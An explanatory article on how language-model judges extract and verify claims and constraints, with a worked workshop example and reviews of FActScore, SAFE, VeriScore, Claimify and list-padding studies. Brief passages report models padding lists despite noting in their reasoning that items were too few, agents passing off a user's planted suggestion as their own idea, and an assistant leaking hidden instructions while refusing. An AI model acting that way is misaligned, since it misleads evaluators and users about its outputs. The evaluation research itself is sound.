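# How reliably language-model judges extract and verify claims, and when they only repeat the prompt

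## What is an extract-and-verify pipeline?

A language-model judge is a language model that people use to label, score or pick things out of text written by another language model, called the subject model. People use judges mostly because reading is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to fact-check short machine-written biographies, which cost about 4 dollars per biography. At that rate, checking the 6,500 biographies they later scored by machine would have cost about 26,000 dollars. The reasoning that many current models write before they answer can be much longer than a biography. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a judge because its reasoning traces are thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), which makes it impractical for people to scan them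 all.

An extract-and-verify pipeline splits a judge's work into two steps, instead of having the judge read a whole answer and return a single grade. An extractor lists the items in a source text, and a verifier decides whether the output contains or satisfies each one. An item is either a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false, or a constraint, which is a condition that an output can satisfy or violate. One model can do both jobs, and the verifier can also be an ordinary program. A yes or no about one small item is much easier to check than a grade for the whole answer. Even a sentence can be too large an item, since Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

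The pipeline involves two prompts that are easy to confuse. The task prompt contains the subject model's instructions and any information that came with them. The judge prompt contains the judge's instructions, sometimes examples or a reference answer, and often a copy of the task prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model to plan a workshop that lasts one day, holds 40 people, costs under 6,000 euros, serves a vegetarian lunch and ends by 17:00. That request is the task prompt. The model reasons first and then writes a plan. Its reasoning covers the five conditions and adds others that the request did not state: the budget works out to under 150 euros per person, nothing should start before 9:30 because some people will come by train, group work needs four small rooms besides the hall, and it would be prudent to keep 600 euros in reserve. The reasoning also includes an idea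 for an evening dinner, which the model drops.

The reasoning is the source text here. A good extractor would return something like this:

1. The workshop lasts one day.
2. It holds 40 people.
3. It costs under 6,000 euros.
4. Lunch is vegetarian.
5. It ends by 17:00.
6. It costs under 150 euros per person.
7. It starts no earlier than 9:30.
8. There are four small rooms for group work.
9. The budget keeps 600 euros in reserve.

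The verifier gets this list together with the final plan, which is the output. Say the plan books a hall and two small rooms for one day, serves 40 people a vegetarian buffet, runs from 9:30 to 16:45 and comes to 5,700 euros. Part of the verifier's table would then look like this:

| Item | What the plan has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Costs under 6,000 euros | Total of 5,700 euros | Satisfied |
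| 5. Ends by 17:00 | Closes at 16:45 | Satisfied |
| 6. Under 150 euros per person | 142.50 euros | Satisfied |
| 8. Four small rooms | Two small rooms | Violated |
| 9. 600 euros in reserve | 300 euros left over | Violated |

The plan also satisfies the other four items, for a total of seven out of nine. That share, 78%, is the satisfaction rate. Five of the seven were already in the task prompt, which isn't a problem when judging whether the plan is good, but matters a lot when deciding whether to credit the model with finding them.

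Real judge prompts look much like this. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a work on memory in AI agents, has its judge label each constraint as applied, violated or not applicable, and give a reason for each verdict. The judge also counts a constraint as violated if the response leaves out a reminder that the constraint requires. Under the same rule, the workshop's verifier would fail a plan on item 9 for never mentioning a reserve, just as it would for spending the money.

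### What people use it for

In fact-checking, the source text is the model's own answer and the items are its claims. The verifier compares each claim with evidence from outside, such as an encyclopedia or search results. (The answer is therefore both the source text and the thing under test, and the verifier looks for support elsewhere.)

Extract-and-verify pipelines are also used to check answers against instructions. The pipeline extracts constraints from the task prompt, and the verifier checks the answer against each one. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, has a judge decide after every turn whether the response satisfies each constraint in force at that point. Some constraints don't need a judge. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) uses 36 deterministic programs to verify all its constraints, which include avoiding the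 letter "e" and writing exactly three paragraphs. A program could also check the workshop's 17:00 limit if the plan gave its times in a fixed format, but checking whether a lunch is vegetarian requires interpreting the text.

The workshop illustrates a more delicate use, checking whether the constraints a model worked out in its reasoning reach its final answer, since they can be lost along the way. *SafeInferCom* (2026), a paper on robot planning, describes models that find a valid plan while reasoning and then lose it by deliberating further. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) allow for the possibility that a model solving a logic puzzle writes the correct solution in its reasoning but submits a different one.

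Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured such losses in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They gave six models pictures together with requests that had a hidden flaw, such as asking about an object that was not in the picture, and had a judge score the reasoning and the final answer separately. GPT-4o recognised the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning traces but in only 17.7% of its answers. The gap was about 15 points for o3 and close to zero for the four open models, mostly because they rarely recognised the flaw at all. All six models are now old, so the figures illustrate the measurement, not how current models perform. The task was also easier than the workshop pipeline's, because each picture had one known flaw that human experts had confirmed beforehand, so no extractor was needed.

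The published method most similar to the workshop check is probably the scanner that Santano (2026) built for transcripts of AI safety evaluations, described in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*. A judge reads the reasoning and the answer and gives the pair a single label. One label, "reasoning abandonment", is for answers that ignore specific considerations raised in the reasoning. On a test set of 60 transcripts, the judge never applied this label wrongly, but it caught only 62% of the true cases (a rough figure, because there were only a handful). A single label per transcript takes less work to produce than a list, but it doesn't show how many considerations the answer kept. Santano also distinguishes consistency, which anyone can assess from the transcript, from faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Testing faithfulness takes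 an experiment, such as planting a hint and seeing what changes.

### From nuggets to rubrics

The extract-and-verify design is older than language models, and people once did both stages by hand. In 2003 TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, included open-ended "definition questions" that no single string could answer. According to Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) in *The Great Nugget Recall*, a human assessor first wrote a list of "nuggets", facts that a person could judge as present or absent in a response, and marked some as vital. The assessor then checked every system's answer for each nugget, matching by meaning rather than wording.

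FActScore turned the direction around. The TREC nuggets came from documents, and the question was how many of them an answer covered. Min and colleagues took their items, which they called atomic facts, from the model's answer itself and looked each one up in Wikipedia. For an answer $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

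and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts that it does not decline to answer. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies. The work also added an automatic estimator, in which a language model splits the text and another step retrieves passages and checks each fact, and its scores came within 2% of the human ones. A known weakness is that the formula rewards saying little. A model that states three safe facts gets 100%.

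SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that the method could check more than biographies. It also added a step that rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own, a step that discards irrelevant claims, and a score that penalises short answers. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracted everything, even "3.2 is a number." Their extractor takes only verifiable claims and uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

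VeriScore keeps SAFE's scoring rule. Here $C$ is now the list of claims in a response, and $S$ is the number of those claims that have support. Precision is $P = S/|C|$ and recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the number of facts a full answer should contain. For $K$, Song and colleagues use the median across models for each kind of task. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$. If a response has 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and $K$ is 30 for that kind of task, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.6.

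Rubrics broadened the kinds of items a pipeline can check. A rubric, a term from education, is an explicit set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the large literature on rubrics in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. In the most fine-grained kind, each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, much like a nugget, except that it can be about tone, format or safety as well as fact. An expert may write the criteria, or a model may read the instruction and list its constraints. Rubrics also changed how the verdicts are used. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) names several works from 2025 that use rubrics or checklists as rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. A verifier's mistake in that setting affects what the model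 learns as well as the reported results.

These methods are in everyday use in 2026. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore to score finished answers and to label individual steps of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable before training on them. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework, calls each judge separately for each criterion, and its verdicts are used for both evaluation and training.

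### Errors at each stage

"False positive" means something different at each stage, so a single error rate for the whole pipeline doesn't show which kind occurred.

For the extractor, a false positive is an item on the list that the source text does not support. "There is an evening dinner" would be a false positive on the workshop list, because the reasoning dropped that idea. A false negative is an item in the source text that is missing from the list, such as the four small rooms. The judge prompt determines what counts as an error. *EvalAgent* (2025) compares two prompts that turn an instruction into a checklist. One forbids any constraint the instruction does not explicitly mention, and the other also allows generally sensible criteria. "There is coffee in the morning" would be a false positive under the first prompt, but quite possibly a good item under the second.

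For the verifier, a false positive is an item that it passes although the output does not satisfy it. It might pass "four small rooms" because the plan mentions small rooms. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, condensed from a real one, in which the criterion was that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to hand over a secret key but revealed the hidden rule by citing it as the reason. The judge passed the response because it was a refusal. A false negative is an item that the verifier fails although the output satisfies it. The workshop plan gives only a total cost, so a verifier that doesn't divide it by 40 might fail the item that sets a limit of 150 euros per person.

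Extractor errors do more than add to verifier errors, because the extractor decides what the verifier measures. Write $L$ for the extractor's list and let $v(i)$ be 1 if the verifier passes item $i$ and 0 if not. The satisfaction rate is

$$\frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{i \in L} v(i),$$

and $L$ sets both the terms of the sum and the number underneath. With the correct list the workshop plan scores 7 out of 9, or 78%. If the extractor misses the four small rooms, the same plan scores 7 out of 8, or 88%. If it wrongly adds the dinner, the plan scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. And if it makes both mistakes the plan is back at 7 out of 9, which is the right number for the wrong list. The plan is the same throughout, and the verifier makes no mistake in any of these cases, so a more accurate verifier would not help.

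In practice, missed items are a worse problem than wrong verdicts because they have no row in the table to recheck, so finding them means going back to the source text. The effect can also differ between subject models. If the extractor performs worse on one model's rambling reasoning than on another's tidy reasoning, a comparison of their satisfaction rates partly measures how easy their reasoning is to extract from.

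An extracted claim can also leave out context that the verifier needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which a guest named John Smith supports government regulations. An extractor shortens it to "John Smith supports government regulations." The verifier searches, finds that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and rejects the claim. That verdict is reasonable for the shortened claim, but the evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

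Pradeep and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the first stage matters in a real evaluation. They automated both nugget stages with GPT-4o and compared the results with those of human assessors on answers that dozens of teams submitted to TREC in 2024. The two agreed strongly on systems' overall scores when the model did both stages, and more strongly when people made the nugget lists and the model only marked which nuggets each answer contained. That increase is to be expected, since both sets of scores then rest on the same lists. Agreement on single questions was weaker, and the researchers say it needs more work before anyone can use the method to diagnose where a particular system failed.

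## How does a language model turn text into a list, and what goes wrong?

The simplest extractor is a language model with a short instruction to list the claims in a text. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to score factual answers. Its prompt instructs the model to split compound sentences, add no new claims and "prefer recall over precision", which means listing too many claims rather than too few. Such a prompt leaves most of the hard decisions to the model, such as how to handle an opinion, a pronoun or a sentence with two possible meanings.

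Song and colleagues found that the extractors in FActScore and SAFE handle such cases badly. Min and colleagues wrote the FActScore prompt for biographies, where nearly every sentence states a plain fact. Claims extracted with this prompt keep their original pronouns, so a list can contain "His notable film credits include The Game" with no sign of whose they are. SAFE reuses the prompt and cleans up the claims in later steps, which add time and cost. The relevance step also discards some checkable claims. Song and colleagues add that the only evidence for SAFE came from biographies, although it was meant to go beyond them.

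The people who compared SAFE's lists with VeriScore's also complained that SAFE had extracted opinions ("I am 1000% better"), private matters ("My grandpa assembled a TV") and claims too vague to check ("All My Sons has key themes"). Some sentences are also hard to split. For example, one sentence says that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. An extractor that cuts this into small facts loses the precedent, which is the actual claim. The comparison was a bit unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance step to save time and money, so the raters saw claims that the full method might have removed.

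### Claimify, step by step

Claimify, the extractor Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, takes a question and a model's answer as input and makes these decisions one at a time.

1. An ordinary program splits the answer into sentences and attaches some neighbouring sentences to each one as context.
2. A language model decides whether the sentence has any checkable content. It can drop the sentence, keep it whole, or rewrite it without the parts that nobody could check. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" should lose the word "iconic".
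3. The model looks for ambiguity and decides whether the question and the context resolve it.
4. The model breaks the sentence into separate claims and adds the context that each one needs to make sense alone. If the question was about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes a claim that John, a celebrity, has called for peace in the Middle East. Claimify puts the added words in square brackets, because inferred content is less reliable than what the sentence states.

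In the third step, which is unusual, Claimify uses context to resolve ambiguous sentences and discards those it can't resolve. Suppose an answer credits AI with advancing renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies, A and B. This could mean that AI advanced both things at both companies, or one at each. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would settle on one each, and Claimify rewrites the sentence that way. If the context only describes both companies as environmental pioneers, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This is sensible in fact-checking, where a misread claim leads to a wrong verdict. It is less obviously right for a pipeline that lists the constraints in a model's reasoning, because any discarded sentence may have contained a constraint.

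Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with the extractors from SAFE and VeriScore and with DnD (Wanner et al., 2024), which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. All four ran on GPT-4o and processed 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. The comparison covered three properties:

- **Faithfulness to the source.** A claim passes if it must be true whenever the source text is true.
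- **Coverage.** A judge breaks each sentence into small details, marks each detail as checkable or not, and looks for it in the extracted claims. A good extractor covers the checkable details and leaves out the rest.
- **Self-containedness.** A judge writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible. A search then gathers evidence for each version separately, and missing context counts against the extractor only if it affects the outcome.

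| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Claims with no harmful loss of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

(The last column is for evidence from Google Search. Bing gave similar figures.)

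Judges produced most of these numbers, so Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples by hand. They agreed with the judge on 75 of 80 faithfulness labels and on 97% of the coverage labels they reviewed. The pattern is more useful than the exact figures, because they were testing their own method with their own framework on one dataset, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Faithfulness to the text is easier to get right, and the methods differ much more in what they include. SAFE and DnD list nearly everything, useful or not, while VeriScore's extractor leaves out the useless items but misses 44% of the checkable details. Raters strongly preferred VeriScore's lists, but that may partly reflect the fact that silly items are much easier to notice than missing ones.

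All four still produce claims that aren't self-contained. Adding the omitted context changed the verdict for about one in nine of Claimify's claims, though some of these changes may be noise because the two versions led to different searches. In other cases the verdict was right for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine shortening a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect." A search could find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the verifier would pass the claim on evidence about the wrong man.

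### Five ways a list goes wrong

Omission is probably the most damaging error. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract requirements from descriptions of three scenarios in which robots work with people. The researchers had written their own list of 71 requirements, and the model missed 28 of them. In one scenario it missed 15 of 26, including the limits that battery charge and human fatigue impose. Their headline figure is much kinder, an 81.8% rate of exact or partial matches, but that is a share of the 55 items the model did list. (A judge compared the two lists, so its own mistakes are in these numbers too.)

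The extractor can also return no claims at all. Wu and colleagues give such an answer a factuality score of zero, which avoids dividing by zero. But if extraction keeps failing, the answer gets the same score as one in which every claim is false.

An extractor can also split one item into several. SAFE turned a single statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. A text that is right about Longwood House then gets credit four times. In the workshop example, splitting "lunch is vegetarian" into "there is lunch" and "the lunch is vegetarian" raises the plan's satisfaction rate from seven out of nine (78%) to eight out of ten (80%).

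Merging claims shortens the list. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" combines two claims, so if only one of the states had a ban, the verifier would have to reject the true claim along with the false one. If the workshop's extractor merged the 17:00 finish with the four small rooms, the plan would fail the combined item and its score would drop to six out of eight, or 75%. Items have no correct size, however. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that someone could keep splitting the plastic bag claim until reaching "California exists", so they don't score extractors on how small their claims are. Someone comparing several models' satisfaction rates mostly needs items to be the same size for all of them.

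Silent correction is harder to notice, because the corrected item looks better than the original. Suppose the workshop reasoning had divided 6,000 by 40 wrongly and set a limit of 130 euros per person. An extractor might correct the limit to 150. The plan, which costs 142.50 euros per person, would then pass even though it breaks the limit the model actually set, and the extracted list would not show the arithmetic error.

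Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, try to prevent this by requiring verbatim copies. They tell the extractor to take each claim exactly as written, even if it seems implausible or contradictory, and add, "Do not fix, rephrase, or interpret claims." They don't compare this prompt with one that lacks these instructions, so how much the instructions help is unknown. Copying a sentence also keeps its pronouns, which can separate them from the nouns they refer to. Oukelmoun and colleagues name this as their pipeline's main bottleneck, because the verifier then reports contradictions that aren't there. Their prompt requires "standalone sentences exactly as stated", but many sentences can't stand alone without rewording. Claimify's square brackets look like a better compromise, since a reader can see which words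 the extractor added. A pipeline could also store the original passage next to each rewritten claim, as Wu and colleagues' output format allows.

The fifth error is adding plausible items from general knowledge. Tagliaferro and colleagues found that Gemini repeatedly introduced constraints that were sensible but absent from the description, such as a safe following distance between a person and a robot. Because these constraints are sensible, a reviewer who reads only the list is likely to accept them. They can also inflate the satisfaction rate. If the extractor adds "the hall has a projector" to the workshop list, most plans will satisfy it, and the model gets credit for carrying out an idea that was not in the source text.

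### Padding the list to reach a minimum

Sometimes the format of the request causes the error. Many pipelines have the extractor return JSON, a machine-readable format, and supply a schema that describes the form of the output and can set a minimum number of entries. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested what models do when the text contains fewer items than the minimum.

In one example, an email contains a single request, but the schema requires at least three. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, returned the request, then another sentence from the email, then "Thanks, Alan".

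The full experiment used 558 real documents from nine annotated sets. The models had to find items such as requests in emails, purchases on receipts, medications in medical case reports and direct speech in novels. Each document had between zero and six true items, and the prompts asked for one, three or five. The main results come from eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with up to 32 billion parameters. Six more models ran on hosted services as a reference. Barali and Paudel preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before the full run, which made it hard to pick a favorable comparison afterwards. Ordinary code scored the answers, so the results don't depend on another language-model judge.

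When a document had fewer than three or five items and the prompt gave no count, 34.5% of the lists were too long. With a minimum of three or five in the schema, that rose to 55.4%, even though nothing enforced the minimum. The controls are strong evidence that the minimum itself caused the increase. It did not lengthen lists when the document already had enough items, and a maximum in the same place left the share of over-long lists almost unchanged. Barali and Paudel also found that when a model had listed exactly the right number of items without a count, adding a minimum made the list too long in 35.2% of cases, compared with 5.0% for a maximum. The minimum clearly lengthened lists for six of the eight models. The exceptions were the two smallest, one of which often produced output that the scoring code could not read.

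One defence is to check that each entry occurs in the document. This removed nearly all the invented entries, but 46.6% of the extra entries passed, because most of them were real text from the document. The check also rejected about a fifth of the entries that matched true items, because some correct entries were not exact copies.

Barali and Paudel tried several other ways of asking:

| What the model was given | Lists that were too long | True items missed |
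|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| A minimum in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, plus a line saying that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| A maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to" a number, in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly" a number, in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| An enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| An enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

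(An enforced minimum means that the software generating the text blocks nearly every attempt to end the list early.)

Each of these fixes has a drawback. Telling the models that fewer entries are fine removes the padding on average, but they then miss more true items, and four of the hosted models still listed more entries than when the prompt gave no count. Allowing "N/A" helps a lot under an enforced minimum but still leaves half the lists too long. Asking for "up to" a number looks bad in the table because it makes more lists slightly too long, but it cuts down the very long ones and gave the best overall balance between wrong and missing entries.

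Two other things developers might try, automatic retries and reasoning before answering, made the problem worse. Some software libraries automatically send a list that is too short back to the model with an error message. Among the replies that Barali and Paudel sent back to Qwen3.5-9B, the share of over-long lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. For Kimi K3, a much larger model, it rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. This isn't surprising, since the error message repeats the minimum, but it means a default setting can turn accurate short lists into padded ones. Letting Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering raised its share of over-long lists from about 45% to over 80%. In almost nine out of ten of its padded outputs, the model had written in its reasoning that there were too few items, then padded the list anyway. Gemma 4 31B changed much less, from 61.8% to 66.1%.

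How often this happens in practice is unclear. Minimums of two or more are rare in public schemas (0.3% of the 9,542 that Barali and Paudel counted), though a minimum of one is more common. They tested no closed models, which may pad lists less, and they cite an experiment in which GPT-5.5 filled a list with invented content in only 3 of 20 trials. Models also invented items when no minimum was set, which may be the most worrying result for someone building an extractor. On the 105 documents that contained nothing of the kind requested, they listed at least one item 34.9% of the time. Requiring at least one entry raised this to 42.3%, and enforcing the requirement raised it to 82.4%. An extractor asked for the constraints in a piece of reasoning could easily report some when there are none.

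### In the text, but the wrong kind of thing

Extractors make the same kind of mistake when no one sets a minimum. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, audited models that read reports on cyberattacks and listed the groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved. The two main models, both cheap, found most of the items on the reference lists but also listed many that weren't on them. GLM-5.3-Flash listed 15 vulnerabilities per report on average, when the reference list had at most two. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more expensive model, was no more precise on vulnerabilities.

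Almost none of the excess was invented. By Qian's estimate, only 1.2% of it had no support in the report. Qian estimates that another 65.6% was background, such as a vulnerability that the report mentions but that played no part in the attack, and 19.9% was relevant to the attack but missing from the reference list. The breakdown seems to include some correct items, about 13% of the total, and without them the background share would be closer to 75%. Two language models assigned these labels, a third settled their disagreements, and Qian had not yet had people check a sample. But moderate labelling errors would not change the conclusion, because the gap between 65.6% and 1.2% is so large.

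An older audit had similar results. In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted GPT-4's errors by type. According to Barali and Paudel's summary, passages that GPT-4 extracted from the text but that weren't on the reference list made up between 11.7% and 48.5% of the errors, depending on the task, while passages absent from the text never exceeded 4.3%. Some of these errors are debatable, because strict scoring marks "The University of Michigan" as wrong if the reference list has "University of Michigan".

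Some models still invent text. In *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction accident reports, 87.4% of a very small Llama model's errors under one extraction strategy were text that did not occur in the report. Under another strategy the figure was 28.8%, and more of the errors were passages from the report that were wrong or imprecise. The Qwen models tested rarely invented text under either strategy.

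For most current extractors, checking that an item occurs in the source text catches the rarer error, an item that isn't in the text, but misses the more common one, an item that is in the text but isn't the kind of thing the judge prompt asked for. The workshop's abandoned evening dinner would pass this check, and so would "Some people will come by train", which is a reason for a constraint, not a constraint. Deciding such cases requires asking separately what role the passage plays, and answering that usually requires reading the surrounding sentences too.

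Asking the same model that question may not help. Qian had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge whether each item it had extracted was related to the attack. It classified 93.3% of the correct items as related, but also 92.5% of the wrong ones that the report mentioned, so its answers were almost useless as a filter. GLM-5.3-Flash did better, classifying 87.1% of the correct items as related, but also 50.1% of such wrong items. A role check therefore needs its own test on items whose status is known, including some that the text mentions only in passing. If the aim is to count what a model inferred itself, the test items should also include constraints that its reasoning only repeats from the task prompt.

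## When does an extracted item only repeat the prompt?

Five of the nine items on the workshop list only repeat the request, but nothing in the list shows which ones they are. To find out, a person or another judge has to compare each item with the task prompt and put it in one of three classes:

- A given item is one that the task prompt already states, in the same or other words.
- A derived item follows from what the task prompt states, but the prompt does not state it.
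- A new item is one that the task prompt neither states nor implies.

One way to apply these definitions is to check whether a plan could do everything the request asks for and still violate the item. If it could, the item is new. The 9:30 start, the four small rooms and the reserve are all new, because a plan could start at 8:00, use a single hall, cost 5,999 euros and still satisfy the request. Otherwise, the item is given if the request states it outright and derived if a reader has to work it out.

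### Hard cases

Suppose the request sets a limit of 17:00 and the model's reasoning includes the phrase "finish before evening". The phrase restates the limit in looser words, so the extracted item counts as given by the prompt. A verifier could reasonably decide that a plan ending at 17:30 satisfies "before evening", even though the plan breaks the request. If the extractor lists both versions, one condition counts twice.

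The model derived the limit of 150 euros per person by dividing the stated budget of 6,000 euros by the stated 40 people. Any plan that meets those two conditions also meets this limit, so a pass on this item adds no information about the plan. But researchers studying the model's reasoning may want to credit it for the division.

An extracted item is new if it is a stricter version of a condition in the prompt. The 600-euro reserve lowers the budget from 6,000 euros to 5,400, so a plan can meet the 6,000-euro limit without keeping the reserve. A judge that compares only topics could easily call the reserve a repeat, because the reserve and the limit are both about the budget. The same goes for a vegan lunch when the request only says vegetarian.

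The model's reasoning may also include a claim about the importance of a stated condition, for example that the 17:00 finish will be the hardest condition to meet because four sessions and lunch barely fit. The finish time is still a given item, but the claim about it is new. A plan can't satisfy or violate that claim, so it isn't a constraint. An extractor that looks only for constraints will return "ends by 17:00" and miss the claim, which is the only thing the model added.

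Whether an item is derived from the prompt or new depends on how much background knowledge is allowed. A request for a vegetarian lunch rules out traditional Parmesan, but only a reader who knows that the cheese contains calf rennet can infer this. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an implicit constraint broadly, as one that a model must infer through knowledge, logic or arithmetic. That seems reasonable, but with enough general knowledge almost any sensible idea follows from a request, such as the idea that 40 people will need toilets. A study therefore has to decide how much knowledge to allow before labelling starts.

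Their results suggest that derived items deserve some credit. On their test set, the open model Qwen3-32B satisfied 59% of the constraints and fully followed 21% of the instructions. After training on worked-out reasoning about such constraints, it satisfied 81% of the constraints and fully followed 58% of the instructions. The test instructions came from the same generator as the training data, and in some failures the model may have inferred the constraint correctly but not carried it out. But the trained model also improved on five outside benchmarks, so inferring unstated constraints is probably a real skill that models have to different degrees.

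### Which classes should count?

Which items count depends on the research question. For judging whether the plan is good, all nine count, and the given ones matter most because the person asked for them. For measuring how well the model understands a request, the derived items are the relevant ones. For testing whether the model's own ideas carry over from its reasoning to its answer, only the new items give clear evidence, because the model can still read the request when it writes the plan and can satisfy a given item without using its reasoning.

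The workshop plan's score depends heavily on which items are counted. The plan satisfies seven of the nine items overall (78%), two of the four that are derived or new (50%), and one of the three that are new (33%).

An item's class also depends on everything the subject model received, including any attachments, standing instructions and earlier messages. If the organiser had attached an email in which someone asked for a 9:30 start, the 9:30 item would count as given, and anyone who compared the list only with the latest request would wrongly call it new.

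### How prompt content gets onto the list

An item can repeat a prompt because the subject model repeated it or because the extractor did. To tell these apart, someone has to check each item against the source text as well as the task prompt:

| | In the task prompt | Not in the task prompt |
|---|---|---|
| In the source text | The subject model repeated the request | The subject model derived the item or thought of it |
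| Not in the source text | The extractor took the item from the task prompt | The extractor copied the item from the rest of its judge prompt, or invented it |

A pipeline that checks items only against the task prompt can't separate the two rows, so it will count an extractor's mistake in the bottom right cell as the model's own discovery.

### When the subject model repeats the request

Reasoning often begins by restating the task. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts sentences from reasoning traces into categories, one of which is "Problem Restatement". Its example is a sentence that introduces a question about a 31-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4-cm necrotizing wound on her foot. An extractor that splits sentences into small facts could get four or five claims from that sentence before the model has done any medical reasoning.

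When an extracted claim only repeats the prompt, the mistake is counting it as a finding, not extracting it, since the claim is in the source text. Instructions that favour completeness make this mistake more likely. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, the extractor must capture every checkable assertion, "including assertions not needed to answer the query", and every claim it lists is included in the denominator of the factual score. The extractor must also point to the smallest stretch of the answer that states each claim. This is a good way to exclude claims that aren't in the answer, but it doesn't exclude a figure that the answer repeats from the question. The extraction prompt in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) defines claims more broadly, to include opinions, predictions and descriptions.

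Some task prompts contain many claims that an answer can repeat. Wu and colleagues test factual answers with real user requests, one of which is a pasted news story about cuts to security funding in Washington, D.C., that includes a figure of 25.2 million dollars and a 44% reduction. If a model's answer repeats those figures, the extractor will list them, the verifier will probably find them on the web, and the model's factuality score will rise because it copied from the user.

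Repeated content can also look like the model's own idea. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions, such as "I think the issue is in...", to tasks like fixing software bugs. Agents sometimes presented the suggestion as their own hypothesis, which the researchers call source confusion. An extractor would record that hypothesis accurately, and only a comparison with the task prompt would show that it came from the user.

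In other cases the agent credited the user. One wrote, "The description correctly points out that the problem stems from uniq's list-based fallback." An extractor that shortens this to "The problem stems from uniq's list-based fallback" removes the only sign that the diagnosis came from the user. This can happen without any planted suggestion, since ordinary bug reports often include the user's guess about the cause.

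### When the extractor takes content from the task prompt

An extractor can also list content from the task prompt as if it came from the source text. Such an item is a false positive and is not evidence about the subject model. Suppose the workshop request required a vegetarian lunch, but the model's reasoning never mentioned it. An extractor that has read the request might list the condition anyway. If the final plan serves vegetarian food, the verifier passes the item, and the pipeline reports that the model considered the condition and met it, even though its reasoning left it out.

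An extractor can make this error only if it sees the task prompt, but there are good reasons to include the prompt. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about where Judas Iscariot led the armed guard to arrest Jesus, with the answer "In the Garden of Gethsemane." That answer can't be checked on its own, but combined with the question it becomes a full claim, that Judas Iscariot led the armed guard to arrest Jesus in the Garden of Gethsemane.

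This claim takes Judas, the guard and the arrest from the question, and only the place from the answer. A single claim still represents the answer fairly, because the answer added one thing. But if the extractor then splits the claim into smaller facts, it could produce "Judas led an armed guard", an extra claim that is probably correct but comes entirely from the question.

The JointCQ criteria would allow an extracted claim that only repeats the prompt. Xu and colleagues treat the question and answer together as the source text. A claim passes their first test if the two together support it, and their coverage test requires the list to include every checkable fact in either. Using both is sensible because many answers are hard to understand without the question. They also flag an answer if any of its claims is false, so extra true claims do little harm. However, a false premise in the question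 could cause the answer to be flagged. The coverage rule would be unsuitable for measuring what a model contributed, because it requires the extractor to list facts already given in the prompt.

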